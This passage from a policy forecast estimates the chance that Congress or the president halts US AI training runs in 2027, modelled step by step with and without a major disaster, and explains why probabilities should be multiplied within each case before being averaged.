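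| Step | No disaster, low | No disaster, high | Major disaster, low | Major disaster, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passes a halt, or a power to order one | 10% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Senate passes it | 10% | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides his veto | 20% | 50% | 40% | 85% |
| It takes effect and stops a run in 2027 | 10% | 30% | 25% | 60% |
| **All four steps** | **0.02%** | **1.5%** | **2.8%** | **39%** |

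The House figure is well below 100% because Democratic leaders have promised legislation on AI but not a pause, even though their party could pass a bill without Republican votes. The Senate figure is lower because at least four Republicans would have to vote to end debate. The chance of a signature or an override is higher than Trump's speeches suggest, since a bill that had won those Republican votes would probably be moderate, or part of a larger bill he wanted.

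Supporters have the most influence over the last step, because they can write the starting date into the bill. If they raised the probability of that step from 30% to 90% with a bill that imposed a pause directly, like the Sanders bill, the high estimate without a disaster would triple to 4.5%. But such a bill would also lose votes, which could easily cancel the gain.

A president could also act without Congress. Without a disaster, there might be a 1% to 5% chance that Trump orders a halt to domestic training, and a 30% to 60% chance that such an order stops a run. This route would then add 0.3% to 3% to the chance of a pause. After a major disaster, there might be a 10% to 50% chance of an order and a 50% to 80% chance that it works, or 5% to 40% overall. Neither estimate includes halts at the government's informal request, which count as company pauses.

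If the two routes are independent, together they give 0.3% to 4.5% without a disaster and 8% to 63% after one. The overall estimate then depends on d, the probability of a major disaster by midsummer:

chance of a national pause = (1 − d) × chance without a disaster + d × chance after one

With d at 2% and every other value low, the result is about 0.5%. With d at 10% and every other value high, it is about 10%. Both results are extreme because they require all the low values or all the high values to be right at once. Their geometric mean, a reasonable midpoint for such a wide range, is about 2%. In the high case, roughly three-fifths of the total comes from the 10% chance of a disaster, so a forecaster could learn more from studying the risk of an accident than from counting votes in the House.

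Keeping the two cases separate also avoids the common mistake of averaging each step over years with and without a disaster before multiplying. With the high values for a statute and d at 10%, the four averages would be about 46%, 31%, 54% and 33%, and their product would be about 2.5%. Multiplying within each case first and then averaging gives 5.2%. Averaging first gives too low a figure because it treats the steps as unrelated, whereas a disaster that persuaded the House would probably also persuade the Senate and the president.
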